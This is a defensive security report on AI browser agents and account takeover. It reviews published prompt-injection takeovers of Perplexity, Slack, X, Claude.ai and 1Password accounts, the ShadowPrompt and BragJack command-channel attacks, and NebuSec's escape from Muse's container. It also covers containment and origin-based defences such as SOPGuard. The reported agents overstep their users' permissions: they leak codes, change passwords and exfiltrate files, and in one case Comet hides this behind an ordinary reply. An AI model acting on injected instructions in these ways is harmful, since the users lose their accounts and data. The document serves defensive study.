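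An attacker can also copy the session. A copied session cookie normally works on another computer, without the password, until it expires or the service cancels it. Scripts in a page usually can't read the cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes the more common route, in which malware reads cookies from the browser's files or memory and criminals then trade the access. To copy a session through a browser agent, an attacker would normally have to gain access to the machine itself or find a site that puts session identifiers in its web addresses.

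Finally, the attacker can use their own computer to log in as the user. Strictly speaking, only this is account takeover. The new session has its own cookie, so it continues after the user closes the browser or removes the agent. If the attacker has also set a new password or registered their own sign-in method, they can log in again after that session ends.

### Why the mailbox matters most

Many services let someone into an account if they can read a message sent to its email address. The message may contain a sign-in code, a sign-in link, or a password reset link. Anyone can request such a message, so the account's security depends on who can read it.

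If a hijacked agent can read the bookkeeper's mail, the attacker can get into accounts that the agent never opened and where she isn't signed in. Her employer could keep the agent away from her payroll service by letting it visit only the company's mail site. But the attacker could still get into her payroll account if the agent could leak an emailed code, even through a narrow side channel.

The attacker needs to read the code before it expires, so a script that keeps running in an open mail page is more useful to them than an agent that summarises yesterday's mail and stops. A forwarding rule would be more useful still, because the attacker could request and receive codes weeks later, even with the user's browser closed.

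The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the rules for federal agencies' services, prohibits using email as a separate channel to confirm a sign-in. But its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* exempts recovery codes, because NIST doesn't count account recovery as authentication. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lets an emailed recovery code stay valid for up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one sent by text message. Commercial services don't have to follow these rules, and some use an emailed code or link as the usual way to sign in.

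The warning that someone has recovered an account often goes to the mailbox that received the recovery code, where a hijacked agent that can delete mail could remove it. NIST partly addresses this by requiring the service to send the warning by post as well if that mailbox is the only address for warnings and the service has a postal address.

### The published takeovers

Researchers have demonstrated takeovers of five accounts through browser agents. These were proofs of concept, and the researchers give no success rates.

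| Account | Agent | What had to be true | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | The user was signed in to Perplexity and Gmail, and asked for a summary of a page with the attacker's comment on it | The account's email address and a one-time sign-in code |
| Slack | Claude in Chrome | The user was signed in to Gmail and asked for a summary of recent mail | A login with the user's identity and message history |
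| X | Claude in Chrome | As for Slack | A completed password reset and a new session |
| Claude.ai | Claude in Chrome | As for Slack | A login with past chats, uploaded files and connected services |
| 1Password | Comet | The 1Password extension was unlocked, automatic sign-in was on, and the user asked Comet to deal with a meeting invitation | A new account password and the Secret Key needed on new devices |

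The Perplexity takeover is the oldest. Chaikin and Sahib published it in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025 for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent at the time. Perplexity put in a first fix two days after Brave's report in July, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. The attack appeared to fail in a test on 13 August, but after publishing, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed this kind of attack and reported it again.

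Zenity took over the Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts with the same email attack that it used to copy a Gmail inbox. An attacker who signs in to Slack with an emailed code doesn't change how the user signs in, so she has little reason to notice. A password reset on X is easier to notice because her old password stops working. The Claude.ai login could expose more because, as Zenity Labs points out, it came with access to every outside service the user had connected to Claude, such as Google Drive and Calendar. An attacker could keep reading her files through Claude without signing in to Google.

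Slack, X and Claude.ai share the weakness with Anthropic's extension, because all three accepted access to an inbox as enough to prove identity in these tests. Any other agent that could read the inbox would have exposed the same accounts.

### An unlocked password vault

The 1Password takeover didn't depend on email. 1Password is a password manager that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault. Signing in on a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, which the software generates on the user's device and the company can't recover. This is a strong defence against an outsider who has stolen only the password.

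A password manager gives much less protection against an agent in a browser where the vault is already open. Once the user unlocks the browser extension, it signs them in to the vault's website automatically. In Zenity's test configuration, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports two outcomes of hijacking the Comet browser's agent. In one, Comet revealed a stored username and password and sent them to Zenity. In the other, it changed the password of the user's vault account and sent out the Secret Key and email address, which was enough for a full takeover. Comet then gave the user an ordinary answer to their question about a meeting.

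A second sign-in factor would have stopped the takeover, because the attacker could have changed the password but not signed in with it. Single sign-on, where an employer's login system controls access, would also have stopped it by blocking the password change. Neither would have prevented Comet from reading entries in the unlocked vault, and each entry could give the attacker a login for another account.

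1Password concluded in November 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, argue that the attack bypassed none of the company's controls, because the extension only did what a signed-in user could do. That is accurate, but a confused deputy attack works in the same way. They add that the extension has no bulk export and gives access to one item at a time. This slows a hijacked agent, but it matters much less once the attacker has a login and can browse the vault.

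In January 2026, 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to the vault's website. Users can also set the extension to prompt them before it fills in a login. In February, Perplexity announced better detection of injections, stricter confirmation of sensitive actions, and a way to block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity Labs consider the site block the strongest of Perplexity's three changes, because blocking Comet from 1Password's website would have prevented the whole attack, whatever the injection contained. However, when Zenity Labs published their findings, users had to turn on the site block and both 1Password settings themselves.

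In a press statement, Zenity (2026) credits Perplexity with addressing the underlying browser-side problem before publication. But in its technical account, the firm expects attackers to find new techniques that get past the improved detection, and it says anyone who keeps the default settings is still exposed.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys. The service stores the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. At sign-in, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The device signs only for the site where the user registered the passkey, usually after asking for a fingerprint or PIN. The service doesn't email anything to the user, and an agent that obtained the signature couldn't reuse it to sign in.

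NIST does not consider passwords and one-time codes phishing-resistant, because a person can enter them on the wrong site. A passkey prevents this and removes the need for an emailed code at ordinary sign-in. But it doesn't protect a session that is already open, so a hijacked agent can still act in that session.

How secure a passkey is also depends on where the user keeps it. NIST notes that any key that syncs between devices is exportable. If the bookkeeper stores her passkeys in a password manager and an attacker takes over that account, the attacker may get the passkeys too. Many services also let people who have lost their passkey recover their account through an emailed link, which an attacker with access to the mailbox may be able to use.

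### Codes kept outside the browser

An agent that can only read the bookkeeper's mail cannot get a code from an app on her phone or from a small hardware device. Such a code would have stopped the takeovers that used emailed codes if the services had required it for account recovery as well as sign-in.

The code has to stay outside the browser, though. NIST accepts two channels that end on the same device only if the device doesn't leak information between them without the user taking part. Many people read their phone messages in a browser tab, and a hijacked Atlas has already opened WhatsApp Web and read a contact list. A texted code that appears in a browser tab offers little more protection than an emailed one.

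The agent can also stop in the middle of a task and tell the bookkeeper that it needs the number shown on her phone, and she may well type it in. Prompts that only require the user to tap "approve" have a similar weakness, because an attacker can keep sending them until the user accepts one to make them stop. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts approval by tap alone.

### Fresh authentication before sensitive changes

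An attacker acting inside a session can take over the account by adding their own sign-in method. NIST therefore requires a service to authenticate the user before adding one. The authentication must be at the highest level the account supports or the highest level at which the new method will work, whichever is lower. The service must also notify the user by a separate route. If the payroll service asks for the bookkeeper's passkey before adding the method, a hijacked agent can't finish the change, even if it can click anything on the page.

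Asking for the current password protects an account only if the agent can't supply it. When 1Password's website asked for the current password, the 1Password extension filled it in. An unlocked vault in that browser was therefore enough to pass the check, even with nobody at the computer. 1Password's optional confirmation prompt would have interrupted the attack, because it appears in a pop-up that the agent can't see.

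Time limits on sessions are a weaker form of the same defence. Under NIST's rules, a session ends after a period without activity, and any activity restarts that period. The agent's clicks look like the user's, so a busy agent presumably keeps the session alive until the overall limit. Constantly asking for credentials isn't a good answer either, because NIST warns that it pushes people into workarounds. Leaving an extension unlocked all day is a fairly typical one.

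### Sessions bound to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) are meant to make a copied session useless. When the user signs in, the browser creates a pair of keys. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key, storing it in the computer's security chip if the hardware allows it. The site then issues cookies that expire quickly. To get a new one, the browser must prove it still has the private key. A thief who copies the cookie can't copy the key, so the stolen cookie soon stops working.

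Ackerman and colleagues announced DBSC for Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the protection has been on by default since late May for Workspace and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, with no setting to turn it off. Google reports a "significant reduction" in theft of protected sessions but gives no figure.

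Other sites have to add support themselves, and they can get it wrong. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes finding two faults that turned a protected session back into an ordinary one while everything appeared to work.

Even a perfect implementation of DBSC doesn't stop a hijacked agent from acting, because the agent is using the browser and device the session is bound to. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from the web standards body W3C, lists this among the things DBSC is not designed to prevent. DBSC also wouldn't have prevented the Slack takeover, because an attacker who signs in with a stolen code starts a new session, which the service would bind to the attacker's computer. DBSC does help if the attacker gets malware running on the victim's computer, because the malware then has to work from that computer, where security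 software has a better chance of detecting it.

### Password managers that hide the password from the model

An agent sometimes needs to sign in to a site during a task. If the user types the password into the chat, an injection can leak it from the conversation. Entering it directly on the page doesn't always protect it either, because in the University of Washington tests Claude in Chrome could read a password that appeared only as dots.

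1Password for Claude keeps the password out of the model's view, though the model does receive the name of the entry, the username and the website. When Claude requests a login, 1Password's desktop app shows the request to the user, who can approve it, pick a different login or refuse. After approval, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. 1Password fills in a login only on a site that matches the saved address, and each approval lasts for one agent session, up to nine hours.

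While Claude controls a browser tab, the 1Password extension also removes its buttons and suggestions from the page, so the agent can't use them to reach other logins. According to 1Password, this happens whether or not the user has set up the integration. The integration currently works only on Macs and doesn't support passkeys.

This design stops an injection from leaking the password or the one-time codes that 1Password generates from the vault. It doesn't hide codes that arrive by email, because the agent can read the user's mail. 1Password lists two other limits among its accepted risks. Scripts on the destination page can see whatever the user submits there, and after sign-in only the agent's own safeguards control what it does. If the bookkeeper approves a login to her mailbox, the agent can collect the codes other services send there, even though it never sees her mail password.

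### One hijacked mailbox and four payroll accounts

Take an attacker who can read the bookkeeper's mailbox through her agent and nothing else. They want a login to her payroll service from their own computer. Write *H* for the set of things the attacker holds, so here *H* = {email}. Each way into the account is a set *R* of things the service demands. The attacker gets in if

*R* ⊆ *H*

for at least one *R*. An extra way in can only make the attacker's job easier, however strong the others are.

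| Payroll account | Ways in | Can the attacker sign in? |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed codes | {email} | Yes |
| Passkey, with recovery by email | {passkey}, {email} | Yes, through recovery |
| Passkey, with recovery by email and a saved code | {passkey}, {email, saved code} | No |
| Passkey, with no recovery by email | {passkey}, {saved code} | No |

If an account uses emailed codes, the attacker requests one, reads it and signs in. If it uses a passkey, the attacker claims to have lost it and registers a new one, so the security of the original passkey doesn't keep them out. The bookkeeper's passkey may still work afterward, so the only sign of the takeover might be a notification in the mailbox the attacker is reading.

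NIST's rules allow recovery by a single emailed code if the account supports only one sign-in factor. If it supports two, the user must present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, present one code and use a sign-in method that still works, or prove their identity again. An emailed code and a texted code don't appear to qualify as different methods, since NIST counts both as codes the service issues on request. The user can instead combine either one with a saved code, which they receive in advance and keep.

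The third account is therefore safe only if the bookkeeper keeps the saved code somewhere the agent can't read. NIST intends people to print it or write it down. If she emailed it to herself, then *H* = {email, saved code} and the attacker gets in. The same mistake would expose the fourth account, where the attacker needs only the saved code and not an emailed code as well.

A "no" in the table refers only to a separate login. If she is signed in to the payroll service in the browser her agent uses, the agent can open it and redirect an employee's salary, unless the service asks for the passkey again before it changes bank details. With email recovery removed, she may also have to prove her identity from the beginning if she loses her laptop along with the passkey and can't find the saved code. That could take days in the week she is supposed to pay everyone.

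## Keeping the agent apart from the user's session, files and machine

The bookkeeper can make her payroll account harder to take over, but she would have to repeat the work for every account her agent can open. Containment can protect all of them at once. It means limiting what a hijacked agent can reach or change, without relying on the model to resist the attack. Sophos, which sells security software, compares this to a shift about ten years ago, when security teams stopped trying to block all malware and started limiting how far it could spread once it ran.

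Isolating the agent is difficult because the user wants it to have much the same access that an attacker wants. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes this trade-off in an agent that Microsoft built to look after cloud systems. Human review made the agent safer but less independent, while permanent credentials let it work alone but raised the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the software around it.

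### Seven restrictions and their costs

| Restriction | Harm removed | Useful task lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Misuse of the sessions in the user's everyday profile | Working in tabs and accounts the user already has open |
| Signed-out mode | Reading private pages or acting in the user's name | Anything behind a login, such as sorting an inbox |
| Sign-in for one task only | Access to the user's other accounts, or to this one later | Unattended jobs that combine several accounts |
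| Blocked categories of site | Misuse of the most sensitive sites, such as banks | Checking whether a payment has arrived |
| Narrow tools | Any action for which the agent has no tool | Using a new or uncommon service |
| No scripts by default | Bulk copying and changes that no longer pass through the model | Extracting a large table quickly, or debugging a web page |
| Disposable cloud machine | Access to the user's own files and programs | Working with local files or an office's internal network |

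Each profile in a browser has its own cookies, history and extensions, so an agent with its own profile starts without the user's logins. But when the user signs in to a site in that profile, she often stays signed in, so after a few months it may hold most of the sessions she wanted to keep from the agent.

A signed-out mode keeps the agent permanently separate from the user's logged-in sessions. The separate browsing context that Trail of Bits recommends would also stop the agent from using the user's existing cookies or writing to her history, so injected text couldn't fill that history with visits to illegal websites. But signing out only helps with services that require a login. Programs on the user's computer often don't require one, and some internal office sites don't either.

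For tasks that need an account, Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to sign in again inside the agent's separate browser, which adds some friction. If the bookkeeper signs in there only to her accounting service, an injection in a supplier's note can't reach her mail. The attacker can still use the accounting account until the session ends, and any webhook they register during the session remains afterwards. Signing in separately helps least when the account is her mailbox, because emailed codes can give access to many other accounts.

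Blocking categories of sites works only if the categories cover the sites where an attacker could do harm. A block on banking sites would stop the agent from making a transfer, but an attacker could still use the agent to change a supplier's account number in the accounting service, then wait for the bookkeeper to send the payment herself.

Narrow tools raise a similar problem. Trail of Bits proposes one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, and acknowledges that a product might need dozens of them. But a Gmail tool that can both read and send gives an attacker enough to forward the inbox. A tool that returns only the amount and due date of each unpaid invoice is much safer, because it can't change a supplier's bank details and never passes the model the note that contains the injection. However, an agent with only that tool couldn't tell the bookkeeper why a supplier charged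 extra for delivery.

Turning off scripts barely affects a user who can wait while the agent clicks through records. It is a much bigger loss for a web developer who wants to know why a page is broken. A product could keep scripts off by default and let the developer allow them on the site being repaired.

A cloud machine and a signed-out browser prevent different harms. A signed-out agent on the bookkeeper's laptop can't open her mailbox, but it may be able to read a payroll spreadsheet on the disk. A signed-in agent in the cloud can open her mailbox but can't read the laptop's disk. If the agent is both remote and signed out, a hijack exposes little beyond the conversation, and she can still ask it to compare office chair prices. Deleting the cloud machine after the task also removes any program the attacker installed there.

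### Files and programs on the user's computer

An agent that runs on the user's own machine can expose local files. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, the user asked Comet to accept a meeting invitation, and Comet then read sensitive files from the disk and sent them out. The 1Password takeover also began with a meeting invitation that the user asked the agent to accept.

The attacks on localhost, which Zenity calls Agent127, used whatever software the victim was already running. According to Zenity, Comet gave the attacker full control of the machine through software for running AI models locally. Gemini in Chrome did the same through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for writing and running code. Edge corrupted an entire database through its administration program. Zenity reported these findings to Perplexity, Google and Microsoft.

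All three attacks needed a suitable program to be running and to accept the agent's requests. The bookkeeper's laptop may well have none, while a developer's often has several. The attacker didn't have to find a flaw in the notebook, because it is designed to run code. Requiring a password on such tools would help, unless the browser is already signed in to them. Blocking all of the agent's access to localhost would be safer, but developers could then no longer use it to test a website before publishing it.

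Zenity says it bypassed Perplexity's block on local files twice because each fix closed only the route Zenity had disclosed and left the underlying behaviour unchanged. Zenity reported both bypasses to Perplexity but doesn't say whether they have been fixed.

An attacker can get past a filter by finding one form of a forbidden request that it misses. The alternative is to remove the agent's ability to carry out the request. For example, the operating system can block the agent's browser from opening the user's files, whatever form the request takes. The user would then have to hand over each file she wants the agent to use, which is tedious if she is attaching forty receipts to an expense claim.

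Zenity concludes, more pessimistically, that an agent that follows untrusted instructions will almost always find another way to reach the same result. That fits filters well, but it fits less well when the agent's software never had the necessary permission. Even then, an attacker can sometimes get around the restriction by exploiting a flaw in the browser or operating system.

Outdated browsers make it easier for an attacker to run code on the user's machine. Trail of Bits warns that many browsers with agents use versions of Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. A prompt injection could send the agent to a page that exploits a flaw Google has already fixed in Chrome. The attacker's code would then run without the agent's restrictions.

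### Who can give the agent orders

An agent also needs protection from other software that could pose as its user or its maker. The software that carries out the model's actions in the browser takes commands from a trusted page or program. An attacker who controls that channel can send commands directly, without hiding instructions in a web page and hoping the model follows them.

In September 2026, the security firm Forever Security demonstrated an attack called BragJack. It requires a malicious extension already running in the victim's browser, so visiting a web page isn't enough. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. With these, it took over the trusted page in each product and sent the agent commands as if they came from the vendor. Nobody has reported seeing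 the attack used on real victims.

| Product | What the extension gained | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | Google fixed it in January 2026 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots and browsing history | Known only from Forever Security's account |
| Edge | Control of the agent | Microsoft fixed it on 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | Known only from Forever Security's account |
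| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | Known only from Forever Security's account |

A malicious extension is dangerous even without an agent. If it has permission to change every page, it can already read the bookkeeper's mail when she opens it. The agent adds the most danger when it can do things no extension can, such as reading the disk or switching on the camera. The vendors' rewards are roughly consistent with this, since Forever Security received $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet but $600 for Claude in Chrome. Companies set their own scales, so the comparison is loose.

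ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability that the security firm Koi found in Anthropic's Chrome extension, let a malicious web page send Claude an instruction that appeared to come from the user. The user only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker gained lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Training a model to distrust web pages gives little protection against this attack, because the text arrives as the user's own request.

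The vulnerability arose because the extension accepted instructions from any site under Claude's domain, and one of those sites hosted a third-party component, made by Arkose Labs, that had an XSS flaw. Koi reported the problem on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and released a fix on 15 January 2026 that made the extension accept instructions from only one exact origin. Arkose Labs repaired its component on 19 February, which also protected people who still had an older version of the extension. Koi retested five days later and found everything resolved.

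Checking the exact origin stops ShadowPrompt but not BragJack, because BragJack's commands come from the correct page, which an extension has altered. To stop BragJack, the browser has to prevent other extensions from changing that page, as Chrome already does for its own settings pages. Until it does, a separate profile offers some protection if the user installs no other extensions in it, so the bookkeeper would have to do without her ad blocker there.

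Running the agent in the cloud doesn't remove this problem, because the user still controls the agent from a device. Muse, Meta's personal agent, runs on a cloud machine, but its Mac app stored the token that controls it. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw that let malware already on a Mac take this token. Wardle used a hijacked session to obtain the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

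### How Meta designed Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It works through the accounts a user connects, such as email and calendar, and can browse the web, fill in forms and make purchases. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack and to limit the damage. Few companies have stated that aim so plainly for a consumer product, which makes Muse a useful test of containment.

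Each user has a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on Meta's servers. The agent runs inside it in a container, a walled-off area with its own files and network connection. The container still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrator rights inside the container don't give administrator rights outside it. The container holds the agent, its tools and the user's working files because Meta expects it to handle untrusted material.

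Meta keeps the sensitive services in the same virtual machine but outside the container. One set of models checks the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injections. A credential store holds the logins for connected accounts. Another service, Sentinel, controls everything the agent sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Permissions can be limited to one task, one transaction or a set period, and there are separate permissions for reading and writing.

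If the bookkeeper connects her mail to Muse, she can let it read messages but not send them, though then it can't chase late invoices for her. If she allows sending, Muse asks her before each email. Meta's executives told Axios they share OpenAI's worry that users will approve such requests without thinking.

Sophos distinguishes keeping credentials out of the text sent to the model's provider from the stronger goal of keeping them away from the agent's software altogether. Browser Use offered the weaker protection in 2025. The model saw only a placeholder, which the software replaced with the real password just before typing. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) still stole credentials from it and got past its limits on which sites the agent could use. Hiding the password from the model achieves little if the software will type it wherever a hijacked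 model directs.

Muse aims for the stronger version. The real credentials stay in the store, and according to Mathrubhumi, the agent works with surrogate tokens. Meta (2026) says this protection also covers passwords the user types into Muse's browser. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which keeps the user's real card details hidden.

### What NebuSec reached

On 20 November 2026, the security firm NebuSec published a laboratory demonstration of an attack that started with one malicious web page and reached the credential store. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) describe which boundaries failed.

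| Boundary | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Muse's built-in browser | Keep a web page's code inside the page | Failed, and the page ran code in the agent's container |
| Sentinel | Stop data from leaving without permission | Failed, and chats and memories left with no request to the user |
| Container | Keep the agent away from credentials and Sentinel | Failed through a flaw in the Linux kernel, which gave full control of the virtual machine |
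| Virtual machine | Keep one user's agent away from other users and the server beneath | NebuSec did not break out |

The attack exploited a flaw in the browser that Muse uses for secondary tasks such as turning a web page into a PDF. The flaw let the page run code directly, so a model that refused every injected instruction would have been just as exposed once it opened the page. Cornelißen concludes that developers must patch any tool that opens web pages, documents or email as promptly as they would an ordinary browser.

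With code running in the container, NebuSec could read and alter the user's conversations and stored memories, and send them to an outside server. An attacker could plant false memories that repairing the browser wouldn't remove. To get the credentials, the researchers needed a separate flaw in the kernel, so the container made the worst outcome harder to achieve. Without the container, the browser flaw might have exposed the credentials immediately.

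Once they controlled the virtual machine, the researchers could access the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel. Sheasha's earlier description of Sentinel as something "the agent can't override" was reasonable for an agent inside its container, but it didn't hold for an attacker who had broken out.

In Cornelißen's reading, the researchers defeated each layer separately, and no layer made up for the failure of the one before it. This is more convincing than NebuSec's account, in which each control worked as designed and the attack still succeeded. That account is hard to reconcile with a gate that let private conversations out without requiring approval.

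According to NebuSec, Meta fixed every flaw before the firm published. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the work. Cornelißen says NebuSec reported that no users were affected, but The Hacker News says the firm's account leaves open whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes.

### How firm the outer boundary is

The virtual machine limited the damage to one user, which matters a great deal for a service with millions of users. However, NebuSec's result shows only that the firm's attack stopped there, which is little evidence of how hard the boundary would be to break.

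Meta's engineers found ways to escape Muse's virtual machines shortly before launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. The report relies on internal documents and an anonymous source at the company. Several of the flaws were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. Meta began repairing the flaws on 27 August, twelve days before the launch, and also restricted which network addresses the machines could contact.

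The source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers expected a massive data breach. In an internal post, Meta's executives described the same work more calmly, as a push to harden the service. Meta offers its highest reward, $300,000, for an escape from the virtual machine, compared with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

### Where to put the gate

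Sentinel ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so one kernel flaw defeated both the container and the gate. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *b*, *s* and *k* be the chances that an attacker has a working flaw in the browser, in Sentinel and in the kernel, and assume that the three are independent. To steal the credentials from Muse as Meta built it, the attacker needs the browser and kernel flaws:

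*P*(credentials) = *b* × *k*

If Sentinel ran on a separate machine, the attacker would also have to get the data past it:

*P*(credentials) = *b* × *k* × *s*

With an invented value of 10% for each flaw, moving the gate lowers the chance from 1% to 0.1%. It helps less with the conversations, because they are already in the container. In Meta's design, the attacker can get them out with the browser flaw and either of the other two, a chance of 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.9%. With the gate elsewhere, the attacker needs both the browser flaw and the Sentinel flaw, which lowers the chance to 1%. Real flaws are probably not independent, since a skilled team that finds one is more likely to find the next.

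Moving the gate outside the machine could conflict with Meta's privacy plans. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta's policies now forbid it to look inside users' machines, although it technically could. Meta plans to release Muse Confidential VM, a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, later in 2026. A gate that Meta ran outside that machine would have to either read the outgoing data, which would defeat the purpose of the encryption, or judge each request by little more than its destination. Encryption wouldn't have prevented NebuSec's attack, because software inside the machine has to work with decrypted data.

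The user can also limit what is in the store. Cornelißen recommends credentials that expire quickly, grant few permissions and cover only the accounts the agent needs. If the bookkeeper had connected only her calendar, with read-only access, an attacker who took over her virtual machine would get her appointments, her conversations with Muse and any files she had saved there. If she had also connected her mailbox, the attacker could request sign-in codes for her other accounts.

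## Rules on what the agent may carry between sites

A separate profile or a signed-out mode protects accounts by keeping the agent out of them. But the bookkeeper wants her agent to read an invoice in her mailbox and enter it in her accounting service, so it needs both accounts at once. A product can let the agent into both and restrict what it carries from one to the other. The same-origin policy already restricts scripts in a similar way, and several groups have tried to write an equivalent rule for agents.

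### One origin per conversation

Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin that has put content into the conversation. Each page the agent loads adds its origin, and each attached file counts as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only there. If it contains several, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

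Write *O* for the set of origins in the conversation and *d* for the destination of a request. The browser allows the request only if

*O* ⊆ {*d*}

An empty *O* passes this test for every destination, a set with one origin passes only for that origin, and a larger set never passes.

This would have stopped the cross-site leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated. Once the agent has read the attacker's page, it can't open the other site where the user is signed in, even if the model fully obeys the injection. A smaller leak seems to remain. The words the user types add no origin to the list, so an attacker's page could still get the agent to send them to the attacker's own site.

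The rule also blocks a good deal of ordinary work.

| Task | Step | Origins already in the conversation | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Open the first shop | None | Yes |
| | Open the second shop | First shop | No |
| Summarise mail | Open the mailbox and read messages | None, then the mailbox | Yes |
| | Save a draft reply after reading an attached invoice | Mailbox and file | No |
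| Fill in a form from a document | Read the document | None | Yes |
| | Open the form | Document | No |

The price comparison fails at the second shop. A search engine doesn't help, because Trail of Bits would treat web search as bringing in several origins at once. The agent could search for office chairs and report the prices on the results page, but couldn't open any result. If the bookkeeper opened both shops herself and shared the tabs, the agent could presumably compare them, though it couldn't put the cheaper chair in a basket.

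The agent can summarize the mail if it stays in the mailbox and doesn't open attachments. It can't complete the form, whether it opens the form or the document first. Even if it starts with the form, reading the document adds a second origin, and the agent can no longer submit anything. The rule allows the bookkeeper to type the details into the chat, but that is most of the work of filling in the form. She could also start a new conversation for each site and copy the information across herself.

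Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and does not report testing it. The rule is strict because it assumes that anything in the conversation may have influenced anything the agent sends.

### How SOPGuard follows the data

SOPGuard tries to work out which sites a particular piece of text came from, and asks the user when that text is about to go somewhere else. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built it into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. It works as follows:

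1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary or a total, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text gets the labels of all of them.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels, or works them out if the text isn't in the database.
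4. If every label matches the page's origin, or the text has no labels, the agent types it.
5. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a pop-up with the origins involved. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

In symbols, if the agent made a new text *r* from the stored items in the set *J*, its labels are

*O*(*r*) = ⋃ *O*(*j*), for every *j* in *J*

Suppose the agent reads an invoice total in the bookkeeper's mailbox and an exchange rate on her bank's site, then works out the amount in euros. The result carries the labels {mailbox, bank}, and typing it into the accounting service brings up the pop-up because neither label matches that site. If the agent then copies a supplier's name from one page of the accounting service to another, the name carries only the accounting service's own label, so no pop-up appears, even though the mailbox's contents are still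 in the conversation. Trail of Bits' rule would have blocked both steps.

The convenience depends on the model identifying *J* correctly. Wang and colleagues scored the labels by dividing the number of origins that appear in both the correct and predicted sets by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the true labels are {mailbox, bank} and the model gives only {mailbox}, the score is 0.5. In conversations with two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower. Labelling every text with every origin in the conversation scored far lower and would have produced many needless pop-ups.

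Some labeling mistakes do no harm. If the model leaves out the mailbox label but includes the bank's, the pop-up still appears when the agent types the amount into the accounting service. The dangerous mistake is to label text with only the destination site, because SOPGuard then lets it through.

The check also covers only the text the agent types into a page. It misses a single click that deletes a record or approves an app, because the click involves no labeled text. For approvals, Hossen's server-side comparison with the user's task would be a better fit.

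### How often agents carried private data across

Wang and colleagues measured the problem with a benchmark called SOPBench. It pairs ten kinds of private page, including banking, email, recruitment records and pharmacy accounts, with five places where data could leak: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, and the researchers added a few saved copies of real ones. No real accounts or people were involved.

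In each attack, the user asks the agent to do something on the private page, which puts private details into the conversation. The user then asks for a harmless task, such as posting a reply, on the other site, where the attacker has planted an injection. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the private data the attacker wanted. They ran each of the 50 pairings 100 times on three open-source agents, but only three times on Comet and ChatGPT Atlas because they had to operate those by hand.

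The table gives the average violation rate for hand-written attacks on X, across the ten kinds of private page.

| Browser | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 61% (GPT-5.4) | 82% (o3) |
| SeeAct | 85% (o3) | 95% (GPT-5.4) |
| BrowserOS | 54% (GPT-5.4) | About 80% (o3) |
| Comet | 37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70% (GPT-5.4) |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 63% (GPT-5.5, the only model tested) | |

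GPT-5.4 leaked most often in SeeAct and least often in BrowserOS, so the software around the model mattered as much as the model. BrowserOS warns its model about injections, which may explain part of the difference.

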